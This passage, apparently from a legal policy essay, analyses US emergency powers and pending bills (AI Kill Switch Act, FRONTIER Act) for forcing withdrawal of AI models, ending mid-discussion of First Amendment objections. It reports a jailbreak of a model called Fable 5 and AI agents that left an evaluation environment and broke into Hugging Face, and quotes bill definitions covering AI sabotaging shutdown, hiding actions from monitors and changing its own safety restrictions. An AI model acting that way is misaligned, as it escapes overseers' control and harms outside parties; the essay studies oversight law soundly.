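The Act's allocation authority is the closest thing it has to a power to withdraw a model. Suppose officials believe that a hosted model helps foreign hackers break into power stations, and the president orders its developer to stop serving it. To defend that order in court, the government would have to establish four things.

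The government would first have to show that the Act covers AI models, which it should be able to do fairly easily. The Act defines materials to include products and technical information, and facilities to include buildings, which would cover data centres. Its definition of services includes work needed to develop or use a critical technology, and the president decides which technologies are critical. Rozenshtein notes that Biden's reporting rule also makes it harder for a developer to argue that AI is outside the Act. The developer could reply that a chatbot helping a student with an essay has nothing to do with defence production, but that objection concerns the order's purpose rather than the Act's coverage.

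The government would also have to show that a power to allocate something includes a power to forbid it. The Commerce Department's regulations support this, since they allow an allocation directive to require a company to refrain from doing something. Their examples include stopping production of an item and prohibiting the use of particular services.

The government has used allocation powers to restrict private business before. In the Second World War, the War Production Board issued "limitation orders" under a 1942 law whose wording on allocation was almost the same as the Defense Production Act's. The Board stopped civilian car production in February 1942 and closed most gold mines that October. When the mine owners sued for compensation, the Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the government owed them nothing (*United States v. Central Eureka Mining*). A developer might likewise have to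 bear the whole cost of a mistaken withdrawal. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Defense Production Act to stop companies exporting scarce masks and gloves without its approval.

But in each of these cases the government stopped one use of a resource to free it for another. Car factories switched to tanks and aircraft, the board hoped gold miners would move to copper mines, and the masks stayed in American hospitals. Withdrawing a dangerous model would free nothing that anyone else needs, except perhaps the chips it runs on.

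The Supreme Court set a related limit in *Steuart & Bro. v. Bowles* (1944), after officials cut off a fuel-oil dealer who had ignored the rationing rules. It upheld the order because a dealer who breaks the rules can deprive other people of scarce fuel, but it added that officials could not use the allocation power to punish. A developer that had just quarrelled with the administration would cite that limit to argue that an order against it was a punishment.

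The scarcity requirement is the most serious obstacle. Before the president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that it is "a scarce and critical material essential to the national defense" and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. This finding would be hard to make for a model that officials want to withdraw because they think too many people can use it.

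The Commerce Department's regulations apply a similar test to services, which weakens any argument that these findings cover only materials and not a hosted model. In the regulations, the department reserves allocation for cases in which priority contracts cannot meet defence needs or would badly disrupt the economy, and it promises not to make any company give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. A full withdrawal would take away the developer's entire market for that model. The department could amend its regulations, but a judge would be suspicious of a hurried change made to justify one order.

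Officials could try to get around this problem by allocating computing power, which really is scarce. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and runs the dangerous model on 20,000 of them. If the government reserved 20,000 chips for military work, the developer could shut down another product and keep the dangerous model running. If the government instead reserved the specific chips running the model, it would have to explain why the military needed those chips in particular.

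Finally, the government would have to prove that stopping the model promotes national defence. The Act defines the term broadly enough to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, and courts usually defer to a president on such questions. The government should therefore succeed if the model threatens power stations, but it would struggle if the danger were online fraud or bad medical advice.

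A court would probably reject an allocation order for a full withdrawal because of the scarcity problem. Rozenshtein adds that judges are sceptical when officials claim vast authority from ambiguous wording. This concern also applied to the Pentagon's demands. Anthropic could have argued, too, that a Claude without its restrictions was a new product, which the Act does not clearly let the government demand. A withdrawal order would avoid that objection because a developer doesn't have to build anything to switch a model off. Retraining a model or adding a new filter would require building something, so the Act may be even less suited to some of the milder measures than to a shutdown.

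The threat of an order can be useful even when its legal basis is doubtful. Baker observes that the possibility of using a power is sometimes enough to get a result through consultation. Later in 2026, Pentagon leaders reportedly discussed using the Act as leverage to make Nvidia bring back Jensen Huang as its chief executive, although the Act gives no clear power to choose a company's managers. The Pentagon denies this, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*, which relays a *Washington Post* report. Anthropic's refusal in February suggests that such threats work less well on a company that knows their legal basis is weak.

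### Emergency powers over foreign transactions

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis of most American sanctions. If the president declares a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, he can prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign citizen has an interest. The Defense Production Act contains no explicit power to prohibit.

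This power requires a foreign link, which limits its use against American developers. Foreign hackers who use Claude would probably count as a foreign threat, and the government could forbid Anthropic to do business with them. But an American company's subscription to an American model has no obvious foreign element. A ban on all foreign users might still force the developer to shut the model down for everybody, as the June export-control order did.

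The law also exempts "information or informational materials" and personal communications that transfer nothing of value. Congress added the first exemption in 1988 and widened it in 1994, so that a president could not use sanctions to stop books, films and news from crossing borders.

These exemptions helped defeat Trump's attempt to ban the Chinese-owned app TikTok in 2020. On 27 September, Judge Carl Nichols blocked the part of the ban that would have removed the app from American app stores a few hours later. He found that it would probably regulate the exchange of informational materials and personal communications indirectly, which the law does not allow. A judge in Pennsylvania blocked other restrictions on TikTok in October for similar reasons. A week before Nichols's ruling, a judge in California had blocked a ban on the messaging app WeChat, mainly on free-speech grounds.

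A chatbot's replies are text, images and computer code, so a developer could argue that they are informational materials too. The government could respond that chatbot users do not exchange messages with each other as TikTok users do, and that working attack code is more like a tool than a publication. The exemption also excludes some information that export controls cover. No court has settled how these points apply to AI models.

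The International Emergency Economic Powers Act works better against foreign software that officials consider a security risk. In June 2024 the Commerce Department used rules based on it to ban the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky from the American market. Kaspersky had to stop new sales within a month and software updates within about 100 days, and it closed its American business that summer. The government could make a similar case against a model hosted in China, but such an order would not reach copies of the model's weights that Americans had already downloaded.

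On 20 February 2026, four days before Hegseth met Amodei, the Supreme Court limited the International Emergency Economic Powers Act in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, ruling by six votes to three that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which officials need clear authority from Congress for measures of great economic and political importance. The ruling would be less of an obstacle to a withdrawal order than to tariffs, because the Act expressly mentions prohibiting transactions. But it suggests that the Court will not read emergency laws broadly merely because a president claims urgency, and an order shutting down a leading American model for domestic users would require a very broad reading of the Act.

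### Closing communications facilities

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 looks more powerful. It lets the president close any facility for wire communication if he proclaims a war or threat of war involving the United States. The legal definition of wire communication is broad enough to include internet cables and some of the equipment connected to them. A separate provision lets him close radio stations in other national emergencies as well. Franklin Roosevelt used the section to take control of communications in the Second World War, but no president has used it to shut down an internet service.

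It is doubtful that a data centre running an AI model counts as such a facility. It sends and receives messages by cable, but its main work is computing the replies. The government could argue that the definition also covers services incidental to transmission, but transmission seems to be a secondary part of what a chatbot provides.

Section 706 is also poorly suited to withdrawing a single model. Closing a data centre could cut off hospitals, banks and other customers that use the same building, and the developer might move the model to another site. The president could instead order network companies to block traffic to the model, but the government would then be controlling communications to regulate a product. Without a real threat of war, a court would almost certainly reject either measure.

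### Can a president act without a statute?

If none of these laws fits, a president might claim that the Constitution itself lets him shut down a dangerous model. The main obstacle is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike that he said would endanger national defence. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that he had no power to do this, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given it to him.

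At the time of that case, the Defense Production Act let the government requisition property under certain conditions. Truman's lawyers said the procedure was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis, but the Court did not accept urgency as a reason to bypass it. Congress let the requisition power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, so the Act would give a president who wanted to seize a model's servers today even less help than it gave Truman.

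Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the steel case has become the usual way to analyse such cases. He thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorised the action and weakest when the president acted against the will of Congress. In between was a "zone of twilight", where Congress had said nothing and much depended on events. Jackson put Truman's order in the weakest category because Congress had considered letting presidents seize factories during strikes in 1947 and had decided against it.

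A withdrawal order without a statute would probably fall in Jackson's middle zone. Congress has not forbidden such orders. It has considered bills on AI shutdowns and remote access to technology without enacting them, but a stalled bill is weaker evidence of its wishes than a deliberate rejection. The president would have the strongest case during an ongoing attack that endangered people and left Congress no time to act. A shutdown of a few days might then survive a court challenge. An order with no end date probably would not, because the longer it lasted, the more time Congress would have had to act.

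### Speed and survival in court

| Power | How fast officials could act | Likely result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, allocation order | Probably several days, since Commerce must prepare a plan and the president must approve any finding of scarcity | Probably fails for a full withdrawal |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act, American developer | Within a day, if an existing emergency covers the threat | Probably fails for American users, with a better chance for named foreign users |
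| International Emergency Economic Powers Act, foreign developer | Within a day in theory, though the Kaspersky ban took far longer | Uncertain, mainly because of the exemption for information |
| Communications Act, section 706 | Within a day of a proclamation | Almost certainly fails without a threat of war |
| President's own authority | Within hours | Probably fails, except perhaps for a short order during an attack |

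All of these powers could be quicker than an ordinary European withdrawal procedure, but only some could match the speed of the export-control order against Anthropic, which came four hours and 21 minutes after the officials' call. An is-informed letter needs neither a proclamation nor a scarcity finding, which helps explain why Commerce used one in June even though the letter's legal basis was also doubtful.

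A developer would probably obey first and sue afterwards. Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to do this if the Pentagon issued an order, because disobeying one is a crime. The maximum penalty under the Defense Production Act is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine would be insignificant to a large developer, but the prison term might persuade its executives to comply, and the government can also ask a court to enforce the order. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the maximum prison term is 20 years.

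How long an unlawful order lasts depends on when it takes effect and how the courts handle appeals. The TikTok and WeChat bans came with advance notice, so judges could block important parts before they took effect. Truman's seizure of the steel mills took effect immediately. A judge ruled against it after three weeks, but an appeals court suspended that ruling, and the government kept the mills for 55 days. Trump's emergency tariffs lasted just over a year before the Supreme Court struck them down.

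In the earlier example, a mistaken 18-day withdrawal cost $400m, or about $22m a day. At that rate, the cost would fall to about $111m if a judge restored access after five days, and rise to about $1.2bn if the case took as long as the steel seizure. Rozenshtein notes that courts can sometimes issue a temporary restraining order within days, but a judge may hesitate to lift a security measure before seeing classified evidence.

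A quick lawsuit is also an unreliable way to correct officials' mistakes about a model. In a case under these laws, the judge would mostly have to decide whether a model is scarce, whether a foreigner has an interest in it, or whether a chatbot's reply is informational material. Answering these questions would not establish whether the model is dangerous. A judge could therefore put a dangerous model back online or leave a harmless one offline, depending on whether officials had used the right law.

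## Bills in Congress that would create a duty to withdraw

Officials would have less reason to stretch old emergency laws if Congress gave them the power to order withdrawals. Two House bills of 23 July 2026 would grant that power. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after certain incidents. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Commerce Department suspend a model it thinks could cause a catastrophe.

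Two other proposals are less developed. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic has privately shared with members of Congress a draft bill that would let only a federal judge halt a model. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a power to block the release of unsafe models but had published no text. Stan (2026) describes these talks in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters, whose sources were aides and a lobbyist.

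| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Anthropic's draft | Senate proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that offer others a system built with over $100m of computing and earned at least $500m from it the year before | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers of very large models that earn over $500m a year from AI or spend over $1bn a year on AI research | Developers of the most advanced models |
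| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred | An "imminent" risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn of property damage | A near-term risk on a similar scale from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model | The government judges a model unsafe |
| Who decides | Homeland security secretary | Commerce secretary | A federal judge in Washington, if Commerce asks | The government, with details unsettled |
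| Required findings | That the incident occurred | A preliminary determination at first, then a written finding with facts and reasons | Whatever the judge needs to be persuaded | Not public |
| Deadline to comply | "As soon as practicable" | Each order sets its own | Not public | Not public |
| Duration | No limit | Up to 45 days, then up to 90 days at a time | Not public | Not public |
| Appeal | To the secretary within 48 hours, and to an appeals court within 60 days | To Commerce within 10 days, and to a court once the order is final | Not public | To a federal court |
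| Maximum penalty for disobeying | $20m a day | $10m per violation per day, and ten years in prison if wilful | Not public | Not public |
| Open weights | Probably only companies that host the model | The developer and its partners, but not strangers who hold copies | Not public | Not public |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The bill's first duty applies before anything goes wrong. A covered company would have to maintain the technical ability to stop its system from answering, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, would have to write the detailed rules within 90 days of enactment.

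A developer that hosts its own model should find this duty easy to meet. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in an evening without any such law. The duty would matter more where cloud partners run their own copies of a model.

The second duty is to obey an emergency order. The secretary can issue one after determining that a covered incident has occurred, which means at least one of four things:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
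- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend, and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100m of economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions.

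Only the second requires harm. The secretary could issue an order if a system hid an action from its monitors even once, whether or not anyone was harmed. The order would still have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so a court would probably reject a full shutdown for a trivial case.

The secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but does not need their agreement. Officials may hear of an incident late, because the company has 15 days after learning of it to report it. OpenAI may have taken as little as ten days to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion, which would meet a 15-day deadline.

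After receiving an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and records, notify users, and confirm that it has carried out the order, all "as soon as practicable". Preserving the weights makes a mistaken withdrawal easier to reverse. The bill sets no separate deadline for cutting off access, though the duty to confirm compliance implies that the company must comply promptly. What is practicable could vary a good deal. A developer might block a chatbot's users in minutes but reasonably take longer to cut off a hospital that needs time to switch to another system.

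The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it must keep obeying the order while the secretary decides. The secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. The bill also sets no expiry date for the order and does not require the secretary to lift it once the danger has passed. Officials could therefore leave an order in force indefinitely, as with the June order against Anthropic.

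A company that defied the order could face a fine of up to $20m a day, after notice and a hearing. In the earlier example, a mistaken withdrawal cost about $22m a day, so even the maximum fine would be slightly cheaper than complying. But the secretary could refer the case to the attorney general, who could ask a court to order compliance, and few companies would defy a court order to save $2m a day.

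### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains the bill's withdrawal power. Unlike the Kill Switch Act, the bill would let officials act before an incident. The power would cover a developer's internal use and further development of a model, as well as public access. The bill would also create rules for safety plans, audits and incident reports.

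The developer's conduct must present an imminent catastrophic risk. The catastrophe would have to involve the model helping to make a biological, chemical, nuclear or similar weapon, or a cyber weapon; committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading control. The word "imminent" may not narrow the test much, because the bill defines an imminent risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of large-scale harm. On a literal reading, a model could present such a risk today even if the feared attack were a year away.

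An order would normally go through these stages:

1. The commerce secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. The secretary can skip this if the danger is too urgent but must explain why in writing.
2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days.
3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. Commerce must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, and it has to show the developer the information it relied on and justify the order.
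4. The secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, with a written finding of the facts and reasons. Each renewal, for up to 90 more days, needs a fresh finding.

Officials could issue the provisional order without a finished technical assessment, so they could avoid the delay that the FDA's health hazard evaluations caused in food recalls. They would need a finished assessment for a final order if the department had published relevant testing methods.

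The largest developers would also have to hire independent verifiers, who would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk they found to the secretary within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office. These are developers that, over three years, have more than $5bn in revenue and spend at least $10bn on AI development.

Every order would have to state the conditions for ending it. Anthropic was not told this in June. The developer could apply to have the order lifted, and Commerce would have to answer within 14 days. That is faster than the hearing, but it would have brought Fable 5 back only about four days earlier than it actually returned. If Commerce kept a mistaken provisional order in place for the full 45 days, it would cost about $1bn, at $22m a day.

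No court could review the provisional order before the final order was issued, except on a claim that the law was unconstitutional. The bill requires Commerce to publish final orders but not provisional ones, although Congress would receive a copy of either within three days. A developer could therefore lose a model for six weeks on a preliminary judgement that neither a judge nor the public had examined.

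The maximum fine, $10m per violation per day, is half the Kill Switch Act's. But anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years, and a court would have to order compliance once the government proved a violation. The prison term would probably worry executives more than either fine.

### Could Commerce still use an export-control letter?

Section 8 would be the government's only way to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Even the president would have to use it, and a developer could sue over a restriction imposed by other means. If this clause had been law in June, Anthropic could have argued that the Commerce Department's export-control letter was invalid.

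Officials might have avoided the clause by citing a ground other than catastrophic risk. The June letter cited a regulation on foreign military intelligence, which is arguably a separate ground. The clause applies whenever catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason, but a developer would struggle to prove that from a letter that gives no reason.

The bill's effect on requests is also uncertain. It bars any "action" with the purpose or effect of limiting a model on these grounds, and the request to delay GPT-5.6 might count as such an action. A request is unenforceable in any case, but a developer could ask a court to declare it unlawful. Most developers would probably prefer to negotiate.

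The clause could also conflict with the Kill Switch Act. Under the clause, other laws can authorise such restrictions only if they expressly mention section 8, and the Kill Switch Act does not mention it. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, developers could dispute whether the homeland security secretary still had power to act.

### Anthropic's draft and the Senate proposal

Anthropic's proposal would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, rather than order the withdrawal itself. Other federal agencies could not suspend the model. The department would have to prove dangers similar to those in FRONTIER and, as in FRONTIER, outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Baker Botts points out that no incident the leading laboratories have recently disclosed caused over $1bn of damage or widespread deaths. That does not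 settle how often officials could use the power, because a judge would be considering what a model might do next.

The Senate proposal would impose a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that companies were taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could also block certain releases, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court.

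The reported terms mention only a power to block releases. That power would not necessarily extend to withdrawing a model already in use, though the senators could have intended both. The senators were also still arguing about who would run the safety tests. Amy Klobuchar, the lead Democrat in the talks, wanted any agreement to require developers to work with government experts on testing.

### The Fable 5 jailbreak under each proposal

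The Kill Switch Act would probably not have let Homeland Security order a withdrawal after Amazon's researchers reported a possible danger in June, because nobody had publicly linked the jailbreak to an actual attack. The bill would require a covered company to be able to suspend a pattern of use that officials considered risky, but does not clearly require the company to do so before an incident.

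Officials might have argued that a jailbroken model is out of control because it pursues a goal its developer did not intend. This reading seems strained. The bill's examples concern a system that defies instructions, changes its own rules or subverts its monitors, whereas Fable 5 was doing what a user asked. The exclusion for "red-teaming or other structured testing" would be another obstacle. Red-teaming means attacking a system in controlled conditions to find its weaknesses, which is roughly what Amazon's researchers did, and the bill does not require the developer to run the tests itself.

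The bill may not have covered Anthropic. It applies only to companies that earned at least $500m from "such technology" in the previous calendar year, and Fable 5 earned nothing in 2025. If the phrase means each model separately, every new model would be exempt until at least the January after its release, when it may be most dangerous. If it means all of a company's expensive AI systems together, revenue from earlier Claude models could count. The cybersecurity agency could settle this in the annual update of definitions that the bill requires.

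FRONTIER would have given Commerce a much clearer power. The secretary could have issued a provisional order on 12 June, lasting until 27 July at the latest, after preliminarily determining that the jailbreak created a material risk of a catastrophic cyberattack. Anthropic could have replied that the model gave attackers nothing new, since weaker models found the same flaws. The bill covers help with a weapon only if that help "is not publicly available", which supports this reply. But its exclusion for public information applies only to information available from a source "other than a foundation model" (a broadly capable AI model), so officials could argue that the tests on rival models are irrelevant.

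The secretary could also have issued a narrower order under FRONTIER, for example suspending Fable 5's coding functions until Anthropic installed a better filter. But the bill does not require orders to be proportionate, nor does it require more notice than the 90 minutes Anthropic was reportedly given.

Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have had to show a judge why the jailbreak could lead to over $1bn of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. On the public evidence, Commerce would probably have failed, unless the NSA could show the judge evidence of a much worse danger in private. How the Senate proposal would have applied is unclear because Fable 5 had already been on sale for three days.

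### The attack on Hugging Face under each proposal

OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face two days before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill. The company said the attack happened during an internal evaluation that prompts models to try advanced hacking. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not cover the incident because the breach began inside a test and OpenAI had not released the model.

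The testing exclusion arguably should not apply, since testing whether a model can escape is a weak excuse for letting it escape. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and OpenAI's agents had left theirs when they broke into another company's systems. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it, so OpenAI could say that the whole episode was part of a structured test, and a court could accept either reading.

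The second problem, like the Fable 5 case, depends on the words "such technology." If they mean each model separately, OpenAI was not a covered company with respect to an unreleased model. If they mean OpenAI's expensive systems together, its revenue from ChatGPT would probably bring the company under the law, and the order could then apply to the unreleased model too. Congress could remove the doubt by explicitly covering internal use and by ending the testing exclusion once a system affects outsiders.

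FRONTIER covers internal use, and its definition of catastrophic risk has no exception for tests. The agents had carried out a cyberattack, probably without meaningful human oversight. Officials would still have needed to find that continued use of the model could plausibly kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1bn of damage. The attack did not cause harm on that scale, but it gave officials better evidence of what the model might do than a jailbreak report would.

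Anthropic's draft might also apply, because it covers cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control. Baker Botts describes the draft as letting the government block a model's "release or use", but "use" may not include a developer's own testing. The Senate proposal might have stopped OpenAI from releasing the model, but on the reported terms it would not have stopped the testing.

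### Agency orders or court orders

An agency can act as soon as its own officials agree, which is an advantage of the two House bills if attackers are already using a model. To match the Commerce Department's speed in June, a judge would have had to hear the case the same afternoon. Judges can sometimes act that quickly, even without hearing the other side, but they will want at least some evidence.

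The argument for requiring a court order is that someone outside the government would check the evidence before customers lose access. That check matters more when officials may be acting in bad faith. Under both House bills, the secretary who issues an order also decides the company's first appeal, and the president can fire the secretary at will. FRONTIER adds an under secretary for AI security, but the commerce secretary appoints this official and can overrule them. This arrangement would do little to reassure critics who suspected that the June order was retaliation.

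Court review after a FRONTIER order is final offers less protection than Anthropic's draft, which would require the government to persuade a judge before taking the model offline. A court could overturn the FRONTIER order only if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful, so an order based on a reasonable mistake would probably stand.

The earlier formula shows how long a judge could take before the delay cost more than the review saved. Suppose half of all alarms are real, and a judge would reject half of the mistaken ones but none of the real ones. If a mistaken withdrawal costs $400m, the judge's review saves 0.5 × 0.5 × 400 = $100m on average. If a dangerous model does $10m of harm an hour, each hour of delay costs 0.5 × 10 = $5m on average, so requiring a court order is better if the judge decides within 20 hours. If the model does $100m of harm an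 hour, the judge would have to decide within two hours.

If the measure is narrow and a mistake would cost only $40m, the judge has just two hours to decide, even at $10m of harm an hour. Court approval therefore seems most useful for a full shutdown of a widely used model when the suspected harm is not already severe. It would usually take too long to be worthwhile for blocking one account or disabling one function.

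As a compromise, an agency could act at once, but its order would lapse unless a judge approved it within, say, three days. At $22m a day, a mistaken order would then cost about $67m. The House bills come close to this. Orders under FRONTIER expire, but far more slowly, and the Kill Switch Act allows an early appeal but doesn't guarantee an early decision.

### Should the law require a whole-model kill switch?

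Anthropic wrote on 15 October to Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who had convened a panel of experts on AI safety rules. It argued that the government should be able to ask a court to block a model when a review finds a serious risk, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. It also opposed any requirement to build a switch that could shut down an entire model if the company lost control of it, arguing that disabling one troublesome AI agent or cutting off one customer would be more effective.

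Narrow measures keep more users online, but they work only if the problem is confined to a particular agent or customer. If every copy of a model had learned to evade its monitors, disabling one would leave the others running, so a switch for the whole model would be useful even if the company hoped never to use it. Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, also has a commercial interest in avoiding full shutdowns.

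The Kill Switch Act partly meets Anthropic's objection. It requires companies to be able to suspend single accounts as well as whole systems, and orders under it must be proportionate. A company could fairly answer that officials may use a kill switch too readily, given that they arguably acted too readily in June without one.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, the think tank that criticised the June order, doubts that the bill would work. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he called it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also argued that the agents at Hugging Face were largely doing what OpenAI had directed them to do. He worries that companies would only meet the government's standard instead of competing to be safer, and that American developers would fall behind Chinese ones, which American law does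 not govern.

Thierer's point about speed is sound for an attack that lasts minutes. An order would do more against a danger that continues for days, such as a model that keeps helping criminals until somebody withdraws it. The worry about a false baseline applies more to detailed design rules than to an emergency power to switch a model off, which sets no standard for how safe the model must be. Thierer is right that an American order would not stop a Chinese model. The power's effect on competition would depend on how often officials used it, and a mistaken order against a leading American model could help foreign rivals.

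Lieu mainly argues that AI now takes actions as well as answering questions, so the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down a rogue model. Supporters can add that the government already showed in June that it would act without such a law. A statute would at least specify who decides and how the company can object. However, neither emergency power would protect companies that comply from lawsuits by their customers.

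Thierer also thinks a mandatory kill switch for any information technology would be "extraordinarily dangerous" in the wrong hands. According to *Reason*, a 2010 proposal for an internet kill switch failed partly because of similar fears about speech and concentrated power. The AI bills are narrower because they would let officials withdraw a particular company's model, not cut off communications in general. But a government could still misuse that power against a company it disliked, whether or not its order would survive a constitutional challenge.

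### Prospects in the new Congress

None of the proposals had become law by early December. The Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January, after which he would have to reintroduce it. Rand Paul's objection in September to another shutdown bill suggests that even a popular bill would need more time than the Senate has left this year.

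Lieu will be in a better position in January, when Democrats will control both chambers. House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, on 18 November. Lau and colleagues report that Moran, his Republican partner, co-chairs a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which already has more than two dozen House members.

FRONTIER had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte. The reported changes would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build new models. None of the reported changes would alter the emergency orders, though the new text is not public.

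The main dispute over FRONTIER is how far it should override state law. The original bill would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers. Trahan's version would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lieu also rejects a federal standard that would stop states from going further. Allowing stricter state laws could reduce support from companies that want one national set of rules. It might also lose Republican votes, which Democrats will need in the Senate.

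The Senate negotiators had not moved forward with their proposal by late October. Anthropic's draft has no public sponsor. Some on the left want to go much further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would pause advanced AI development until a new department had staff and safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version would stop companies from deploying unreleased systems during the pause, so it mainly targets future models.

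President Trump, who has opposed AI regulation, could veto any of these bills. He might find an emergency power easier to accept than a licensing system, because it would apply only in rare cases and his cabinet would control it. FRONTIER's exclusivity clause could make that bill less attractive to him by limiting what his administration can do under other laws.

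## First Amendment objections to forced removal of models and outputs

Even if Congress passed a clear statute settling the doubts about export-control and emergency law, a developer could still argue that a withdrawal order violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. This argument matters especially for orders like the one Anthropic received in June 2026. The 2018 export-control act exempts such orders from the usual law on challenging agency decisions, but judges rarely read exemptions of this kind to rule out constitutional claims.

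The objection has four premises:

1. A model's code, weights or outputs are protected expression.
2. Withdrawal burdens that expression because of its content.
3. The government cannot justify the burden under the test that courts apply.
4. An order without prompt court review is a prior restraint, a ban on expression before it occurs, which courts rarely allow.

If the first three objections are correct, the order is unlawful however carefully officials prepared it. The fourth is about procedure, so a judge who accepted it could strike down an order even if the model was dangerous. All four fail if the model involves no protected expression.

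### Code and weights

The idea that code is speech comes from lawsuits over encryption in the 1990s, when American export rules required a licence to publish encryption software online. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court in California ruled for a professor who wanted to publish his encryption program. It held that source code, as cryptographers use it, is expressive, and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never issued another, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent.

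In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But code also makes computers do things, so the court gave the government more room to regulate code than books. The court returned the case to a lower court without deciding whether the export rules were lawful.

A 2026 ruling, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, is less favorable to developers. It concerned a New Jersey law that makes it a crime to give unlicensed residents files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun. Judge Krause (2026), writing for a federal appeals court in February, agreed that the First Amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use or intent. She told courts to consider the code's technical nature, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its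 purpose, and what it communicates, if anything. The publisher lost because it had described its files too vaguely for the court to apply this test, and the court did not decide whether the files were speech.

In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to reverse that decision. It argues that under *Junger* a program's function matters only when a court asks whether a regulation is justified, whereas Krause requires the publisher to prove first that the program is expressive. The Supreme Court's docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), shows that New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November and that the petition was still pending on 2 December.

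The order of proof could matter in an emergency, because a developer that wants its model back within days would need to go to court with evidence of how people use it. Two weeks after Krause's ruling, a Florida judge adopted her test and refused temporary relief in another case because the complaint lacked the necessary facts.

Model weights would probably do badly under Krause's test, because few people read them for ideas. But researchers study them to learn how models work, so a laboratory that publishes weights for that purpose has a better claim to First Amendment protection.

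The encryption professors also wanted to publish their code, whereas the developer of a hosted model keeps its code and weights secret. Withdrawing the model doesn't stop the developer from sharing either with anyone. The code cases are therefore most useful against an order to take down open weights, and the developer of a hosted model has to base its objection mainly on the model's outputs.

### Are a chatbot's replies speech?

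The best-known ruling on this question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had used its chatbots, killed himself. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, partly on free-speech grounds. According to the Free Speech Center, Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage". But she let the company assert its users' right to receive that output.

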